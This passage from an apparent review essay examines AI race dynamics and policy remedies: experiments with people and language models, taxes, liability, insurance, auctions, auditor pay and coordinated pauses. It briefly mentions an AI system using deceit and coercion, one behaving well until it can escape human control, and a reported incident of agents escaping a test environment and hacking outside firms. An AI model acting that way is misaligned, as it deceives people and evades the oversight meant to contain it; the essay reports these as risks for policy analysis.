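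Cimpeanu and colleagues then made the best-connected teams permanently safe, whatever their payoffs. At a 50% risk, converting a small number of them moved many other teams towards safety. At a 10% risk, where speed was better for the teams, converting the same number reduced unsafe practices much less. In the long race, making only the best-connected team permanently safe was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where that lowered the teams' payoffs.

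This might mean that regulators can concentrate on a few large developers, but only if a large developer collects a separate prize from every rival it faces. The benefit of the network almost disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's payoff by its number of neighbours. The assumption of separate prizes may be roughly true of a company selling AI products in dozens of markets. If all the developers are competing for one prize, such as being first to AGI, having more rivals doesn't multiply what the winner gets.

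### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of this game online, each in the role of a company, and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, a player chose to advance one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and the unsafe choice also earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

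Only a winner, or players who tied, could lose all their earnings from the race in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected earnings if both are always safe | Expected earnings if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
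| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, would affect how often they were unsafe. They found neither effect. They added the 10% group later, and it was somewhat less safe than the other two.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. In one of the statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant in a similar analysis. Averaged over all situations,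 players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly less safe. Both findings came from exploratory analyses and need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

The experiment supports the idea that people match a rival's carelessness. It doesn't test whether practices spread because people imitate those who succeed, since each person played only one race and never saw how people in other races did. The stakes were also tiny, and a setback never hurt anybody else.

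### Language models playing the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices varied enormously:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
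| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

A seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, was between the other two Gemini models. These averages combine different ways of playing. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so it responded to the risk far more than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while the Claude Opus 5 players used only two.

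Two of the models also played with more competitors. GPT-5-nano chose unsafely 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, as the theory might suggest it would. However, the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of competition.

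These results are weak evidence of how AI companies would behave. Telling a model to act as someone who likes risk, instead of someone who avoids it, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models also may not always have understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison are newer, and Pham and colleagues did not report the same test for them.

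### Would companies that plan ahead do better?

Companies plan as well as copy their competitors. Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed their game with players who calculate the best response among four simple strategies instead of imitating each other. At maximum risks of 10% and 60%, the equilibrium is to start unsafe and then either stay unsafe or copy the rival. At 90%, it is to start safe and then copy the rival. Imitation leads to much the same outcomes when players respond strongly to differences in payoff. Planning doesn't remove the problem at the two lower risks, because being unsafe is the better response there.

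The safe outcome at 90% is partly due to the experiment's rules. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who starts safe against an unsafe rival stays half a step behind and can't suffer one. In reality, a careless developer in second place can also cause a disaster.

In Han and colleagues' original short race, safety would be only slightly easier to sustain if teams planned rather than imitated. When *s* is 1.5, two teams that are always safe have no reason to change if the risk is above 67%, but safety spreads by imitation only if the risk is above 78%. Between those thresholds the race is an assurance game, so teams that trust each other could stay safe where imitators would not. With five teams, the thresholds rise to 87% and 94%, so extra competitors make safety harder to sustain whether teams plan or imitate.

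Imitation could also lead to worse outcomes in practice than in these models, where teams compare average payoffs that include the losses from disasters. Real developers mostly see who is ahead. Pham and colleagues report that winners in the human experiment had been unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Anyone who copied the winners without checking how many later suffered a setback would have learned to be unsafe. If accidents are rare or companies hide them, unsafe practices can look successful at almost any level of risk. Making accidents public could therefore change what developers copy, even without fines.

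## Which taxes, liabilities, subsidies and audits make safety pay?

In the first example, a charge of 2.5 on each hasty act made all ten developers careful, but everyone knew exactly how much harm haste did. Real regulators don't know this, even when they know who all the developers are. The schemes below differ mainly in who has to estimate the harm and who loses if the estimate is wrong.

Suppose a developer with $10 million in assets is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm to other people. The expected harm is $10 million. A $1 million precaution would halve the risk. It is well worth taking because it would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but without outside pressure the developer gets none of that benefit.

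### Taxing expected harm

The standard remedy in economics is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they can expect to cause others. If a developer who spends *x* on care has a probability *p*(*x*) of causing an accident that does harm *h*, the tax is *p*(*x*) × *h*. The developer then wants to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is also the total cost to society. In the example, the $1 million precaution cuts the tax from $10 million to $5 million, leaving the developer $4 million better off.

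The regulator has to estimate the risk before anything has gone wrong. The precaution still pays if the estimate is too low, as long as it is more than a fifth of the true risk. An estimate that is too high can stop useful releases. If the model would earn $12 million, the developer would release it at the correct tax, but not if the regulator overestimated the risk threefold and charged $15 million.

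Charging developers only after harm happens doesn't require an estimate of the risk, but each developer then relies on its own estimate when deciding on precautions. A developer that puts the risk at 0.01% expects to pay $100,000 and skips the precaution, even if it could afford the full bill. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles work out which taxes would be efficient, but stress that these are hard to apply when developers have limited liability or disagree with the rest of society about the risk. They also study combining testing with regulatory approval, which doesn't guarantee an efficient result but lets society have many of AI's benefits at a lower risk.

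Compute is much easier to measure than risk, so a government might tax each FLOP instead. This may be a reasonable way to raise money, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that AI taxes have purposes besides correcting for harm. But a FLOP tax is a crude safety measure, because careful and careless developers pay the same tax if they use the same amount of compute.

### When the developer can't pay

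Under liability law, nobody has to price the risk in advance, because a court awards damages once the harm is known. But Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that liability gives people too little reason to take care if they could cause more harm than they can pay for. The developer in the example can lose at most its $10 million, so its expected liability is only $100,000, although the expected harm is $10 million. The precaution would reduce that liability by $50,000, so the developer won't spend $1 million on it.

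In general, a risk-neutral developer with assets *y* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*). In the example, the precaution pays only for a developer with more than $200 million. Poorer developers also release too many models. One with $10 million would release this model for a profit of $200,000.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Taking the precaution then removes the whole liability instead of halving it, so the precaution is worthwhile for any developer with more than $100 million. But a court has to decide what proper care would have been, which is difficult for a new technology. A developer that takes proper care also pays nothing for the $5 million of expected harm that remains, so it may still release too much.

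**Compulsory insurance** makes the precaution worthwhile if the insurer can see whether the developer has taken it, because taking it lowers the premium. A policy covering the full $1 billion would cost at least $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. The developer wouldn't buy one voluntarily, since 99% of the premium would go towards harm it could never pay for anyway. Having to buy a policy also makes the developer consider whether the model is worth at least $6 million to it, the true cost of the release.

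If the insurer can't observe care, compulsory insurance can make developers less careful. An uninsured developer with $300 million would take the precaution because it would have a lot to lose. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it gains nothing from being careful. An insurer therefore needs much the same information as a tax authority, but it has a reason to look closely because it loses money if it misjudges the risk.

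**Minimum assets.** A regulator could instead admit only developers that can pay for the harm they might do. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) points out that this may wrongly exclude people with few assets. A $1 billion minimum would exclude a developer with $10 million that was willing to pay for the $5 million of harm it was expected to cause. It would also exclude nearly everyone who adapts published models.

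Shavell's 1986 paper discusses several other remedies. Courts can extend liability to a richer party that has some control over the developer, such as a parent company. Regulators can require particular precautions, if they know which ones to require. The threat of prison can influence people who have no money to lose, but criminal penalties are costly to impose.

### What insurers offered in 2026

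Some insurers were already inspecting AI systems in 2026. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that the specialist insurer Armilla tests a model for weaknesses before agreeing to cover it and checks how the client manages risk. Armilla refuses to cover any uses related to medical diagnosis or mental health. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers both companies that design models and companies that use them.

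The available cover was small, though. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models paid up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, another AI insurer, said that the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sold it. In the example above, $50 million of cover would cost about $500,000 at a fair price, and the precaution would cut that premium by $250,000. Requiring developers to buy this much cover would therefore not make a $1 million precaution worthwhile.

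Ordinary business insurance was becoming less helpful. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard policies for much of the US market published optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Some cyber insurers explicitly cover AI, but a policy that pays up to $5 million may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. The insurance broker Aon estimated that over 90% of insured AI risk was in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI losses, and an insurer that hasn't priced AI risk can't offer a discount for reducing it.

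Insurers were also introducing products for smaller firms. In November, Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reported on a policy, on sale from January 2027, for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. It covers losses when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy could encourage users to supervise their agents, but it has little to do with how carefully a developer trains a model.

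Insurers worry most about many claims at once. An Aon executive said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims caused by an error at one AI provider. A flaw in a widely shared base model could cause many claims at once, and some policies already exclude such events.

Insurance can also discourage openness. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurance could strengthen the industry's voluntary safety commitments. If a company had recorded a safety problem internally, its insurer might be able to refuse to cover its directors' personal liability. This would give directors a strong reason to deal with reported problems, but also a reason to prefer that nobody report them.

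### Making developers pay before a catastrophe

A court can't collect damages after a disaster that destroys the company, the insurer or the court. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* proposes charging developers for such risks earlier, when a smaller accident reveals them. The aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, including harm no insurer could cover.

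Suppose the same carelessness that creates a 1% risk of catastrophe also creates a 10% risk of a near miss. To add the $10 million of expected catastrophic harm to the developer's costs, a court would have to award $100 million in punitive damages for a near miss, on top of compensation. If a precaution halves both risks, it saves a rich developer $5 million in expected punitive damages. But a developer with only $10 million can't pay $100 million, so a near miss bankrupts it. Cutting the risk of that from 10% to 5% is worth $500,000 to the developer, which is ten times what the precaution saved it without punitive damages but still too little to make the precaution pay.

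The approach also works only if near misses happen. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical drug company whose AI system uses deceit and coercion that neither the company nor the developer intended. A system that understood its situation better might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, leaving no earlier accident to punish. A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger risk.

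Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government act as insurer and require every AI developer to pay it a fee based on risk. The fee has the same effect as a tax on expected harm, and it gives developers a reason to be careful even if a catastrophe would leave nobody able to pay compensation.

The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers. Trout would reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted score best, which under certain assumptions makes honesty the best strategy. The rewards would have to be large, because a developer that gets the estimate lowered by a tenth saves a tenth of its fee.

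Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds. They put up money in advance, earn interest from the developer and lose the money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests adding an interest surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety. On a $1 billion bond, half a percentage point of interest is $5 million a year, enough to pay for the precaution in the example. Investors can't fail to pay because they have already put up the money, but somebody still has to measure safety well enough for the index to reflect real precautions.

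### When several developers cause the harm together

Suppose AI agents from ten companies together cause $1 billion in damage, and no court can tell how much each contributed. Each company could have spent $1 million to reduce the expected damage by $5 million. If the ten split the bill equally, each precaution saves the company that takes it only $500,000, so no company takes one. Splitting the bill unequally would give at most four companies a financial reason to act, because the precaution saves a company money only if it bears more than a fifth of the bill.

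Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the general problem, using the example of a team whose members share what they produce and can't observe one another's effort. In Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), a set of lecture notes, the proof runs roughly as follows:

1. At the efficient level of effort, a member who does slightly less saves about as much effort as the team loses in output.
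2. To deter this, that member's pay has to fall by at least the whole loss.
3. Nobody knows who did less, so everyone's pay has to fall by that amount. With *n* members, total pay falls by *n* times the loss.
4. A team that shares out exactly what it produces can reduce total pay only by the loss itself.

No rule for dividing the output can therefore give every member enough reason to make the efficient effort. By the same reasoning, no way of splitting a fixed penalty among developers gives each of them enough reason to take care.

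The problem goes away if the total that developers pay can exceed the harm. If each of the ten companies has to pay the full $1 billion, a company that takes a precaution saves the whole $5 million. Somebody outside the group has to keep the extra $9 billion, and Holmstrom saw running such schemes as an important role for an outside party. For AI, the government is the obvious candidate. Border describes another solution, which pays each member a bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing otherwise. But once one developer has failed, the rest get nothing however careful they are, so this creates another assurance game.

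The companies also have to be able to pay. Ten companies with $10 million each can together pay only a tenth of the damage. Rasmusen (1987) also found in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work if the members dislike risk. Rasmusen's alternative, a "massacre" contract, punishes all but one member when the result is bad. It works in more cases than any other contract that keeps the money within the team, but a court seems unlikely to adopt it.

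Friedman (2025) proposes holding AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damage so that they monitor one another. Holmstrom's result assumes that nobody can see who was careless, but rival developers may see this better than a court. If the firms share the damages equally, though, each of five firms pays 20% of the damages when another causes a catastrophe, while each of a hundred pays 1% and has little reason to spend money on monitoring.

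### Subsidies for the leader or the laggard

A government can also subsidise computing power in the hope that developers will use some of it for safety. In the imitation models above, teams had to be safe to earn rewards, but a compute subsidy has no such condition, so its effect depends on how developers use the extra resources.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance gives a developer a better chance of winning a prize, and a disaster hurts them all. Three numbers matter:

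- ***α*** is how quickly safety improves with the compute spent on it.
- ***β*** is how quickly performance improves with the compute spent on it.
- ***θ*** is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. At *θ* = 2, a 1% rise in performance reduces safety by about 2%.

If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, this factor is 1.19 when *θ* is 0.5 and 0.71 when *θ* is 2. Cheaper compute therefore makes identical developers safer if *θ* is below *α*/*β* and more dangerous if *θ* is higher. A tax on each FLOP has the opposite effect, so it could increase the risk of a disaster if safety doesn't become much harder as models improve.

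Jensen and colleagues compared subsidies for two developers, one of them twice as good at turning compute into performance. The subsidised developer could buy compute at half price. When *θ* was moderately high, subsidising the leader was safest. Subsidising the laggard made the race closer, which gave both developers more to gain by moving compute from safety to performance. When *θ* was higher still, it was best to subsidise nobody. Subsidising the laggard was safer than subsidising the leader only when *θ* was low. If only the winner could cause a disaster, *θ* had to be so low that better performance made safety much easier.

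Subsidising the developer that is more worried about safety can also backfire. If developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, helping the more worried one is reliably better only when the disagreement is very large and only the winner can cause a disaster. If they disagree about how bad a disaster would be, helping the less worried one is often better, because that developer would sacrifice more safety to keep up if it were losing.

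A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its competitors can no longer keep up and the developer can spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the danger. This assumes that developers care only about winning, not about having powerful AI sooner.

Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by computing the equilibrium for many chosen values and don't claim to have proved them. A government would need to know how far ahead the leader is, whether losers can cause disasters and, above all, the value of *θ*, for which there is little evidence. Giving the discount in return for a commitment to a certain level of safety would probably be safer, but the paper leaves that option for later research.

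### Auctions that reward more than the minimum

A safety standard gives developers no reason to do better than the standard. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose creating that incentive with an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid even if it loses. A developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model comply, which it can't get back.

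The regulator scores each model and bars any that fall below a threshold. Developers may deploy all the others. The regulator then pairs these at random and gives the developer of the safer model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. In equilibrium, a developer that values the premium at *v* spends

*c* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*

where *c* is the cost of reaching the threshold and *F*(*z*) is the share of developers that value the premium at less than *z*.

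Suppose the threshold costs $40 million to reach, and developers' valuations of the premium are spread evenly between 0 and $50 million. A developer that values it at $30 million outbids 60% of the others, so its expected gain from the premium is $18 million. It spends half of that on extra safety, which brings its total safety spending to $49 million, and keeps the other $9 million as profit. It therefore takes part if deploying the model is worth more than $31 million to it, whereas under a plain standard deployment would have to be worth more than $40 million.

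Bornstein and colleagues report that, in simulations with invented valuations, the auction increased spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a plain standard. Spending 20% more need not make models 20% safer, and the size of the increase depends heavily on the cost of meeting the threshold. If developers' total valuations are spread evenly, the paper's formula gives an increase of about 19% when meeting the threshold costs a quarter of the highest valuation, but only 12% when it costs half. The auction hardly changes participation when meeting the threshold is very cheap or very expensive.

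The auction requires a single score that developers can't easily manipulate, and higher spending must produce a better score. Bornstein and colleagues checked the second condition by training image classifiers with different amounts of data on minority groups. A measure of unfairness fell from 22.6 to 9.4 as the minority share rose from 5% to 50%. There is no comparable test for catastrophic risk, and the more expensive model in a pair might just be the one its developer prepared better for the test.

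### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

Governments may lack the staff to examine every model. One proposal is a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and every AI company must hire a licensed private auditor to check that it meets them. If companies choose their own auditors, they may prefer lenient ones, as banks could shop around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

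Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, compare two ways for a government to pay these auditors. A bounty pays an auditor for catching unsafe companies. A vigilant incentive pays it every time, unless the government discovers that it missed something. A good auditor spends 1 more than a poor one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a poor one never does. For a government payment of 1.2, the paper's formulas give these profits:

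| What companies do | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant incentive, good auditor | Vigilant incentive, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most, because companies can often tell how capable their auditor is. They behave safely under a good auditor, which then catches nobody and earns no bounty. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because the auditor never collects it and still loses 1. Auditors therefore stop investing in better tests, and unsafe practices return. Bounties also give auditors a reason to invent or exaggerate violations.

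With the vigilant incentive, a good auditor in the bottom row does better than a poor one as long as the payment exceeds

(extra cost of a good auditor) / (1 − *q*²)

where *q* is a poor auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. It is squared because an auditor has to catch both companies in a race to keep the payment. In the example, any payment above 1 is enough. If poor auditors caught half of all unsafe companies, it would have to be above 1.33.

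A weakness remains when companies are safe whoever audits them, because a poor auditor then earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2 (top row). Auditors can become complacent, after which some companies stop being careful. In the simulations, many but not all auditors invested in good tests where safety needed support.

The scheme also requires the government to discover what the auditors missed, so it needs its own monitors who understand the newest models and can check a sample of the audits. Bova and colleagues warn that auditors might collude with companies or come under their influence, and that good auditors might not enter a business where one missed problem could ruin them.

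They favour moderate payments, because generous ones keep auditors strict even when the risk is low. As in the earlier race models, this strictness is a drawback only if a disaster wouldn't harm the public much. When they added harm to the public equal to a fifth of the benefit of having the technology early, the market did much more good and overregulation mattered less.

### Many small developers

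Suppose an industry has total assets of $2 billion, divided equally among its developers, and each can take the $1 million precaution from the first example. The table shows how much the precaution saves a developer under four of the schemes. In the shared-bill column, we assume the developers cause the harm together and split the cost equally.

| Developers | Assets of each | Strict liability | Negligence | Shared bill | Tax on expected harm |
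|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $500 million | $2.5 million | $5 million | $1.25 million | $5 million |
| 15 | $133 million | $0.67 million | $1.33 million | $0.33 million | $5 million |
| 100 | $20 million | $0.1 million | $0.2 million | $0.05 million | $5 million |

With four developers, every scheme makes the precaution worthwhile. With 15, strict liability and the shared bill no longer do, and with 100, only the tax does. Full compulsory insurance would work as well as the tax if insurers sold it and could observe how much care developers take.

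The tax has this advantage because somebody examines every developer in advance, and the total cost of doing so rises with the number of developers. In the example, each precaution is worth $4 million to society after its own cost, so examining each developer is worth up to $4 million, whether there are four or 100. If a small developer could do at most $10 million in harm, the same precaution would prevent only $50,000 of expected harm, and neither the precaution nor the examination would be worth the money. Regulators should therefore choose whom to examine by how much harm a model could do, however small its developer is.

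Auditors' pay and the government's work in checking audits also rise in proportion to the number of companies audited. In the auction, extra developers don't weaken the incentive, because each model always competes against one other, but the regulator has to test more models and pay more premiums. Developers' small size is a greater obstacle than their number. A developer with $20 million can't spend $40 million on reaching a threshold, so it has to give up the release, find a backer or publish without approval.

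## Can developers restrain one another without a central authority?

Taxes, damages and audits need an authority to administer them. Developers in different countries have no common authority, and developers in one country may want to slow down before their government acts. Even then, they can reward and punish one another. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and examines what such coordination would require.

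### The threat of a future race

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gets 5 if both are careful, 6 if it alone is hasty, and 2 if both are hasty. If the two meet only once, each does better by being hasty. This can change if another round follows each one with probability *δ*. Suppose each developer is careful until the other is hasty, and then is hasty in every later round, a strategy economists call a grim trigger. A developer that is hasty first gains 1 immediately and loses 3 in every later round. It expects *δ*/(1 − *δ*) later rounds, so it has no net gain if 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*) is at least 1, which requires a *δ* of at least 25%.

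This assumes that the rival responds in the very next round. If it needs two rounds, the cheating developer gains its extra 1 twice, and *δ* has to be at least 50%. If it needs four, *δ* has to be at least 71%. Restraint also breaks down if everybody knows which round is the last. Both developers will be hasty in that round whatever happened before, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

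A trigger strategy that permanently ends cooperation after one breach is risky when developers can misread each other. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop a single mistake from starting a cycle of distrust, and that it may be unclear whether a company has kept an agreement. They name five factors that favour cooperation: high trust, shared upside (mutual caution is worth more), low exposure (a developer has less to lose by being careful alone), low advantage (a developer has less to gain by being hasty alone) and shared downside (mutual haste is worse). The last four are the changes to payoffs mentioned earlier.

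In the earlier assurance game, a developer needs to be 67% sure that its rival will be cautious before caution is the better choice. Changing any one of the four payoffs by 1 in favour of caution lowers this threshold to 50%. The prisoner's dilemma is harder to fix. Raising the payoff for mutual caution from 5 to 7 turns it into an assurance game, and so does cutting the payoff for exploiting a careful rival from 6 to 4. Low exposure and shared downside don't turn it into one on their own, because they affect only the payoffs when the rival is hasty.

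Promises can help if other developers can tell when the promises apply. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. That would make racing less advantageous and leave a careful leader less exposed to being overtaken. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to AGI, so the rival could hardly count on its help.

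### When one round can end the game

A race to AGI might have a prize that ends the game, which ordinary repeated games lack. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, the extra danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

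A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger, and works like the assurance game if the loss is larger. Suppose being first is worth 100 more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The gain is then 20, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the danger lowers each one's payoff by 10, but not if it lowers it by 30.

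In the repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability. A country that cheats has better odds for one round, after which its rival accelerates too. Leaving aside profits made before AGI, a grim trigger then works if

*c* > (chance that AGI arrives in a round) × (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

With a danger of 10 and a gain of 20, restraint holds only if the chance that AGI arrives within one round is below 50%. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month, the chance that it arrives before a response is 26% when countries respond within six months, so restraint holds, but 71% when they take two years, so restraint fails. The countries could escape the prisoner's dilemma just by watching each other more closely, without changing the prize or the danger.

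Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If one puts the danger at 5 and the other puts it at 30, the first may cheat while the second still expects an agreement to hold.

### Keeping pace with safety

Developers can slow down without stopping. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research or institutions' readiness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless the frontier is above the threshold, in which case both firms face a hazard *λ* of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard can rise with the frontier's distance above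 the threshold, but the calculations are simplest if it is constant.

A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Future profits are discounted at rate *r*. Two firms that start level at the threshold can then expect the following, measured in years of their current profit:

- **Pacing.** Both move at speed *g* and stay at the threshold. Profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) and nothing goes wrong, so each firm's future is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).
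- **Racing.** Both move at speed 1. Profits grow at *α* − *β*, but the hazard reduces their value just as extra discounting would. Each firm's future is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

Pacing is worth at least as much if its denominator is no larger, which means

*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) ≤ *r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)

The *r* cancels, leaving *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). The right-hand side is the growth in profit that each firm gives up when both slow down. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.2, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so pacing is better if the hazard is at least 10% a year.

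Even then, the firms may race. A leader that slows down alone loses (1 − *g*)*α* of its growth, or 20% a year in the example, because its rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. Only when both slow down does each get some of this back. That produces three regions:

| Hazard above the threshold | Example | What firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 10% a year | Racing only |
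| Between the two values | 10–20% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing with a grim trigger or with a simpler rule under which the leader waits for its rival to catch up before both move on together. In the top region, a firm with a small lead would rather wait safely at the threshold for a while than keep racing, even if it expects its rival to race throughout.

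Firms give up less by pausing when safety research is faster. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example fall from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%. But once the frontier is above the threshold, a pause doesn't remove the danger until safety catches up. With a hazard of 15% and a discount rate of 30%, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about a year. Otherwise, both would race.

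The firms' own cutoff is also a poor guide to what is safe for everyone else. At a hazard of 5% a year they race, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years is then 39%. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

### Models that rivals can't see

Companies can use a model internally long before they release it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also covers a case where a firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag *L*, when the rival deploys its model. A firm that cheats can therefore race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival then starts racing too, but at the same speed, so the lead is permanent.

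The paper's formulas give the longest lag at which pacing can survive. The table uses the same example, with a discount rate of 30%:

| Hazard (a year) | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 6.7 | None |
| 11% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 6 months |
| 12% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 13 months |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 years |
| 25% | 5.0 | 2.9 | Any |

Secrecy does the most harm where pacing is only slightly better than racing. An outside evaluator who works inside a company and reports its progress would shorten the lag before rivals learn of it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for this role. Transparency doesn't guarantee restraint, though. With any lag, racing also remains an equilibrium for two evenly matched firms, because a firm that slows down alone gives up profit without making anyone safer.

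One weakness of this version is its assumption that an internal model creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If internal models can already cause harm, watching only what companies release misses some of the danger as well as some of the competition between developers.

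Seeing a rival's actions sooner can help end a race, although it can occasionally make cooperation harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

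The paper then adds the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. With little trust, two firms always race. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race forever, and with high trust, a permanent race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely. But faster detection also reduces what a firm loses by waiting and stopping second. At moderate trust, some extra transparency can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, which returns only when detection is fast enough.

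### Why a pause gets harder to keep

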